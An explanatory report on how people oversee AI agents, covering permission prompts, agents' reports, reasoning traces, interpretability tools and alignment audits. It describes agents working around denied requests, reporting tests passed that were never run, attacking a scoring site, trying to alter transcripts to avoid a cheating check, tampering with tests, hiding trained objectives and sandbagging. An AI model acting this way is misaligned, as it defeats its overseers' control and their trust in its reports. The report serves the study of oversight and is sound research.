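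The usual remedy is to match the prompt to the action's risk. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* would require a preview or explicit approval for high-impact actions, and lists payments, deletions, permission changes and messages to other people among the actions that need a set procedure. If only ten of the 200 requests concern such actions, the user can spend a minute on each and finish in ten minutes. But someone has to classify the actions correctly, and classifying them by command name would let the setup script through. A better prompt would state the effect, such as "this deletes 340 files, and you have no other copy".

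Permissions also don't show whether an action is part of the task. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* reported agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked. Agents also look for other ways to get the same result after a user denies a request. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to delete a folder may overwrite its contents instead. It helps to tell the agent which outcome to avoid as well as refusing the command.

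### What an agent's report leaves out

Most people start reviewing an agent's finished work by reading its report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared such reports with logs of what the agents had done. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session.

A low share can be reasonable, because many actions are routine, such as opening a file, and a report that mentioned all of them would be as long as the log. The risk is that the agent chooses what to mention, so its report can omit an important deletion even if it describes the other work accurately. About 0.3% of the actions in the study matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting whole folders.

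The study counted 1,148 irreversible commands in 5,475 sessions, about one for every five sessions, which is few enough for an interface to list every one beside the report. The list would come from the log, so the agent couldn't leave anything out, but the list would miss a deletion hidden inside a script.

Reports can also contain claims that the log doesn't support. In one session the agent reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched the text of the test files and never run them. In another it reported sending its changes to the shared copy of the program, but the log showed no such step. The researchers picked these cases from 99 claims that a simple matching rule could not classify, so they don't show how common such claims are. A language model that the researchers used to check claims against the log was too lenient, judging 67% of the 99 claims supported, while a person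 reading the same logs judged 36% supported. An organisation that has one model check another model's report could overestimate the report's accuracy in the same way.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports drift towards the original plan. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and running a program. They then measured how much of the report's sequence appears, in the same order, in each of the other two:

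repair index = share found in the plan − share found in the log

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, change it and run the tests, but skips the tests and then reports all three steps. The plan contains all three reported steps in order, and the log contains only the first two, so the index is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

The median index was zero, so the typical report did not resemble the plan more than the work. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Part of this rise follows from the index's definition, because when an agent carries out every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan is also in the log, and the index can't be above zero. The drift toward the plan is therefore probably weaker than the correlation suggests. An overseer still has reason to read the log when an agent has changed course, because a report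 that follows the old plan is then least accurate about the order of the steps.

The researchers suggest treating claims about actions differently from claims about results. An interface can link "I edited the settings file" to the edit itself. For "the bug is fixed", it should link to the action that verified the fix, and mark the claim if the log contains no such action.

### What helps people find errors in a trace

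Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then had 12 people try three summaries of an agent's trace. The first was a flowchart of the main steps, which works like a timeline. The second was a short text with links to the agent's screenshots. The third listed the requirements for a right answer, whether the agent had met them, and the assumptions it had made. The full trace was always available.

| Summary | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when it was right | Average time |
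|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows that the agent visited the right website but doesn't show that it misread the price there.

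In a final study, another 12 people judged answers with either the ordinary trace or an improved version that added requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant steps and screenshots. Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary trace and 77% with the improved one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each version, and that the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers.

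Participants who caught an error did so faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But those who missed one were more confident that the answer was right, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements contributed to this higher confidence. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement also got a tick when the agent wrongly reported meeting it.

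Links to the original steps therefore save time but don't guarantee that people will use them well. The trace can also be wrong. In the first study, a user ordering a pizza read in the log that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, although the basket contained only two.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied errors that leave no visible sign. They asked 36 people who knew the programming language Python to complete six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made an automatic check fail in two, and had a fault that the check did not detect in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

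Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults, or 39%. When they missed a fault, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79% of the time. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes the repair, so it doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have been enough.

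A visible failure may make people more alert for a short while. When a task with a hidden fault immediately followed one with a failed check, participants fixed 12 of 24 faults. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. These numbers are small, so the difference may shrink in a larger study. The participants who fixed faults also spent more of their time not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking. An organisation that measured oversight by clicks and keystrokes would miss this work.

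In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants who watched an agent live described switching between a panel with its plan and another with its actions on screen. They often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

An alternative is to select what a person reviews. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without review differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed this difference.

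The best cues often come from someone who knows the subject. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, a researcher checked an analysis of walking flies by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate as a fly walks, so if the two lines don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. He could see this at a glance, without reading any code. But the plot does not reveal every error. Some programming languages number video frames from zero and others from one. If an agent confuses the two, every label shifts by one frame, but the lines still alternate.

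### Written reasoning as evidence

Traces often include a *chain of thought*, the text in which a language model works through a problem before it answers or acts. A model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Writing out intermediate results can therefore help the model reach a better answer, and reading them can help the overseer see how it got there.

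METR's researchers relied heavily on the agents' full reasoning. From the actions alone, the attack on Hugging Face could have looked like an attempt to steal the test answers. The reasoning indicated that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. It also showed that they had recognised the attack as outside their task.

Most overseers don't see an agent's full reasoning. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found separate reasoning text in only 11.5% of the sessions they analysed. The median length of this text was 40 characters, which suggests that the software had stored summaries rather than the reasoning itself.

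Even the full text may not state what led to the answer. The model does a lot of computation for each token, none of which has to appear in words, and it may in effect have settled on an answer before it writes the argument. Developers also tend to reward models for right answers, whether or not the models accurately describe how they reached them. Passi and Singh call such reasoning unstable evidence that is often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. They describe it as an explanation given afterwards, but most current systems write it before the answer, which makes it more likely to influence the answer but doesn't guarantee that it does.

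Researchers can insert hints to test whether such reasoning is faithful to what influenced the answer:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a note that an expert prefers B.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. They count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

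If a model switches its answer on 200 questions after seeing a hint and mentions the hint on 60 of them, its reasoning reveals the influence 30% of the time. Some switches happen by chance, so the researchers also need to know how often the model changes its answer without a hint.

The test shows that written reasoning can omit something important, but the problem may be smaller in longer tasks than the test suggests. A model can follow a simple hint without mentioning it, but planning an attack over several days would be harder without writing down some of the steps. The test also covers only influences that researchers thought of inserting.

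Readers may put too much trust in reasoning that sounds sensible. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, people gave the logic of the agent's steps as a reason for accepting wrong answers, and METR's reading agents sided with the agents they were reading about. None of these studies varied whether people saw the reasoning, so they can't show how much it contributed to these judgments.

A statement of bad intent in an agent's reasoning is much stronger evidence of bad behavior than its absence is of good behavior. Suppose a system tampers with its test in 1% of runs. Its reasoning seems to mention tampering in 60% of those runs, and in 0.1% of the honest runs because of misleading wording. If the reasoning seems to mention tampering, there is an 86% chance that the system tampered. If it doesn't, the chance is still 0.4%, compared with 1% before anyone read the reasoning. An overseer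 can act on the first result, but the second isn't enough to rule out tampering in a run where it would do serious harm. For that she needs the log of actions, or evidence from the model's internal states that doesn't depend on what the model writes.

This evidence may also weaken once models have a reason to hide their intentions. If developers penalise reasoning that mentions tampering, models may learn to tamper without mentioning it. The agents in METR's investigation wrongly believed that a program would check their transcripts for cheating, and they put considerable effort into finding ways to alter the transcripts.

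## Turning a model's internal states into something an overseer can use

Early in its training, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish or Arabic, and nothing in the answers explained why. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic, which makes the model, found a cause by translating the model's internal states into English. In one Russian case, the translations suggested that the model had treated small, irrelevant cues as signs that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, which paired English translations of prompts with untranslated answers.

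A model's internal states are its *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes for every token at each layer, or stage, of its calculation. Everything the model writes comes from its activations, so they can contain information that its answer and written reasoning leave out. An overseer can't read thousands of numbers, so researchers need another program to turn them into a score, a word or a sentence. That program can leave out something important or add something that wasn't in the activations.

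### Probes

A *probe* is a small statistical model that looks for one thing in the activations. To find out whether a model represents a user as a native Russian speaker, a researcher could:

1. collect prompts by native Russian speakers and by other people, and label them;
2. run the model on these prompts and record its activations at one layer;
3. fit a formula that predicts the label from a weighted sum of the numbers;
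4. test the formula on new prompts.

A probe produces a score, which an overseer can use as an alarm if someone has measured how often it is right. Probes can also find concepts that nobody taught a system. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) showed that many human chess concepts can be predicted from the activations of AlphaZero, which learned chess only by playing against itself.

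A probe reduces the activations to a single score and discards everything else, so it finds only what someone thought to look for. Nobody would have built a probe to detect native Russian speakers before the model started answering in Russian. A probe can also detect the wrong thing. If most of the Russian speakers' prompts used to train it mention Moscow, it may detect mentions of the city instead. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model used it to choose its answer.

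### Features with written labels

A *sparse autoencoder* learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, without anyone having to choose a concept in advance. It rebuilds each activation by adding up a few of these features. A person or another language model then reads the passages where a feature is most active and labels it. An overseer looking at one word of a prompt might see the labels "Slavic languages", "alcohol" and "requests for help".

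The rebuilt activation is only approximate, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the dictionary can have unpredictable gaps. If a concept has no feature of its own, the overseer can't tell from the list that it is missing.

The labels can be wrong too, because whoever writes one usually sees only the passages that activate the feature most strongly. A feature labelled "criticism of governments" might respond to any angry writing if the angriest passages in the sample happened to be about politics. To test the label, researchers can give it to someone who hasn't seen those passages and ask them to predict which new passages will activate the feature.

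### Descriptions in ordinary sentences

Researchers can also train a language model, or "oracle", to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them, as Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) did in *Activation Oracles*. In their example, a model playing the word game Taboo has to get the user to guess "tree" without using the word. The oracle's answers reveal both the aim of the game and the secret word.

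Oracles learn mostly from examples for which researchers already know the right answer, which limits what they can practise on. The natural language autoencoder that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6 needs no such answers for its main training, which works as follows:

1. One language model receives an activation and writes a description of it.
2. A second model sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
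3. The first model earns a reward for descriptions that let the second rebuild the activation accurately.

The measure of accuracy is

share of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations / average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than guessing the mean scores 0. The trained versions scored 0.6 to 0.8, so their reconstructions missed 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations. The score doesn't show what is missing, and even a small missing part could include a fact the overseer needs.

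This training does not reward descriptions for being true. Given a text about a historical dynasty, the first model may name a king the text never mentions, perhaps because the wrong king still points the second model towards the right dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such invented details usually fit the general topic. A claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

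The researchers also tested whether a description captured something the model used. Opus 4.6 was asked to complete a couplet whose first line had someone see a carrot and have to "grab it". At the end of that line, the description mentioned a rabbit, although the model had not yet written the word. The researchers replaced the rabbit words in the description with mouse words, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The change worked about half the time, and the model then usually ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". This suggests that the description had probably captured part of the model's plan for the rhyme.

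### Whose knowledge a description contains

A model that describes activations also has its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier methods on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. The describing model received the activations of a target model that had read a text about the country. For comparison, a model of the same type received the text instead of the activations.

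With Llama 3, the better method answered 64% of the questions correctly on average, the same as the model that saw only the text. With Ministral, the better method scored 61% and the text-only model scored 68%. So a good score on these questions is not evidence that a description contains anything beyond the text.

Li and colleagues also trained a program to reconstruct the original text from the activations, often well enough to answer the same questions. A describing model may also reconstruct the text and then answer the questions itself. When it had knowledge that the target model lacked, it tended to make up an answer from that knowledge. An overseer who reads that a diagnostic model "has recognised heart failure" could therefore be reading the describing model's own conclusion.

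Newer methods face the same problem. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives text reconstruction as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate. Text reconstruction also complicates one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' main findings, that the descriptions can reveal when Opus 4.6 recognizes a test without mentioning it. The descriptions referred to a test more often for transcripts of tests than for real conversations, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. But the same pattern would appear if the describing model had reconstructed the text and judged for itself whether it looked like a test.

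### Words the model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, avoid this problem by doing without a describing model. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer, they calculate

J = average of (change in the final layer's activations / small change in this layer's activations)

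The researchers take the average over many positions in 1,000 prompts, so that J reflects what an activation generally leads the model to write rather than its effect in one text. Multiplying a new activation by J and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The overseer sees the highest-scoring tokens as a short list of words. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

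In some safety tests, the lists contained "fake" and "fictional". Removing the corresponding representations could make the model behave maliciously when it had not before, which suggests that its good behaviour had partly depended on treating the situation as a test. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lists contained "secretly" and "trick".

The lens produces words without a sentence to connect them, so a reader who sees "fake" while a model processes an invoice has to guess whether the word refers to the invoice or to the whole situation. The basic version also covers only concepts that a single token can name, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. A list without worrying words is weak reassurance, because much of the model's processing takes place outside the representations the lens reads.

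### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The methods so far mostly look for ideas that people already have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap: Concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts that people lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. This directly tested whether knowledge can pass from a machine to a person, because the players had to apply what they had learned to new positions rather than just say whether they found an explanation clear.

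The researchers began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. They hoped to find ideas that the program had learned late in its training. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with weaker lines that it had considered. They then searched for a concept vector v, a list of weights on the activations z, that satisfied

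v · z(chosen line) ≥ v · z(weaker line)

at every step of the line. In other words, the weighted sum had to be at least as high along the chosen line as along the weaker one. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.) Among the vectors that met this condition, they took the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to leave most weights at zero.

Many of these vectors described something well known, or applied to only one position. Two filters removed them:

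- *Teachability.* The researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
- *Novelty.* They tried to rebuild each concept from patterns in the activations for grandmasters' games, and again from patterns in those for AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match, which removed another 27.1% of those that remained.

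Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying AlphaZero's lines | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
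|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later, that weakness let AlphaZero give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position.

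Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. Only four grandmasters took part, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have just learned to look for strange moves. When the researchers taught the early version of AlphaZero, they compared lessons on a concept with lessons on random positions. A similar comparison with the grandmasters would have shown whether the particular concepts mattered.

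This kind of learning mainly reduces an overseer's underreliance. A grandmaster who understands the queen sacrifice will no longer reject it as a blunder. But the players learned to agree with AlphaZero, which makes sense only because it plays better than they do. An overseer who learned to agree with a less reliable system would also learn its mistakes.

### Searching for faults nobody has named

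An overseer often has to find a fault in a system without knowing what it is. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help with this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They built models to rely on an irrelevant feature, such as a blurred background, then tried feature attributions, concept-based explanations, and rankings of the training examples that had most influenced an output. None reliably revealed the fault to a user who didn't already know about it, especially when the feature was hard to see. Feature attributions also raised false alarms about models without such a fault.

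*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may still reveal unknown faults. Its method compares explanations of faulty models with those of sound ones, but an overseer rarely has a sound copy of the system.

Researchers have since tried such searches on language models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training was scored and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that looked for the aim, without being told what it was, found it. In a similar exercise by Taylor and colleagues, the models' answers alone were not enough to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests.

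Four teams are too few to show which tools led to success, since teams also differ in skill. The same people also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) add in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that audits take a lot of researchers' time and that it is hard to know whether an audit has found everything.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used AI agents as the investigators. They gave each of 56 versions of a language model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained it not to confess. An agent could chat with the model and use one other tool before making ten guesses about the behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, so even a successful agent could leave an overseer with nine wrong guesses.

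Agents succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% without using the internal states of the model under investigation. With this tool, another AI wrote many varied openings of texts, and the model continued them outside the usual chat format.

Tools that used the activations helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, agents did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. One tool altered the activations to make the model more honest, and success fell to 22.3% overall. The altered models often confessed to faults they did not have, so the agents followed false leads.

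Some internal evidence was useful. In one of the easier models with a bias against AI regulation, agents found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoder features, and 14 with activation oracles. But agents also failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. Its features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, yet the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

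These figures may not apply to human investigators. The investigators were copies of a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with a limited budget, and a human expert might have understood the clue about programming contests. The researchers also planted each behaviour through narrow training, which may make it easier to find than a fault that develops gradually. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report better results from internal evidence, using the model from Marks and colleagues' study. Agents given descriptions of the model's activations found the cause of its behaviour more often than agents without them, and could find it without seeing the training data. This result comes from one model, however, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool's value varied greatly between kinds of model.

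### A model that teaches its user

If overseers have trouble interpreting evidence from a model's internal states, the model could help them. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim et al., 2025) proposes *agentic interpretability*, in which a model takes the initiative in helping a person understand it during a conversation. The model keeps track of what the person knows and misunderstands, and chooses its explanations accordingly. For example, if a user has mentioned that they know little about gravitational waves, it can start with the basics.

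A radiologist might ask such a system why it marked a head scan clear. It could skip what she already knows, such as what a bleed looks like, and explain that it is less reliable on scans taken after surgery, which she may not know. The grandmasters had no explanations of this kind. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies.

The same knowledge of the user could make a wrong explanation more convincing. If the system has learned that the radiologist never opens earlier scans, it can base a false conclusion on one of them. It doesn't have to intend this, because training on people's ratings can make wrong answers more convincing, as Wen and colleagues found.

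The chess study tested the grandmasters on new puzzles after the lesson, which is a partial safeguard. Someone other than the teaching system should choose the overseer's test cases and include some that the system gets wrong. If the lessons work, she will get better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. That improvement is much stronger evidence than her own sense of having understood.

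### What a non-specialist can use today

Most overseers can't see a model's activations. A hospital or an employer that pays for a commercial model normally receives only its answers. For some open models, which anyone can download, the website Neuronpedia offers descriptions of activations and the word lists from the Jacobian lens. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026), a post on the site's blog, introduces the descriptions. These tools are useful for learning what such evidence looks like, but nobody has shown that they help a radiologist or a recruiter catch more errors.

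Anyone who does read a description should treat it as a lead to check:

- Does the input contain what the description claims? A false detail doesn't make the whole description worthless, but it shows which parts to distrust.
- Does the same claim appear at neighbouring tokens?
- Does the output change when the suspected cause changes? One of the prompts that Opus 4.6 answered in Russian mentioned vodka. The researchers replaced the word with "champagne" and still got a Russian answer, so vodka alone could not explain the switch.

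An overseer can also learn a lot without any internal evidence. In Sheshadri and colleagues' study, agents that used only ordinary chat reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond with the user. A person can use the same method by asking a chatbot many different questions.

Specialists can do the rest of the work and pass on what they find. A person overseeing an early version of Opus 4.6 would have had little use for its activations. They would only have needed to know that the model sometimes switched languages, which prompts made this more likely, and whether the developers had corrected the training data.
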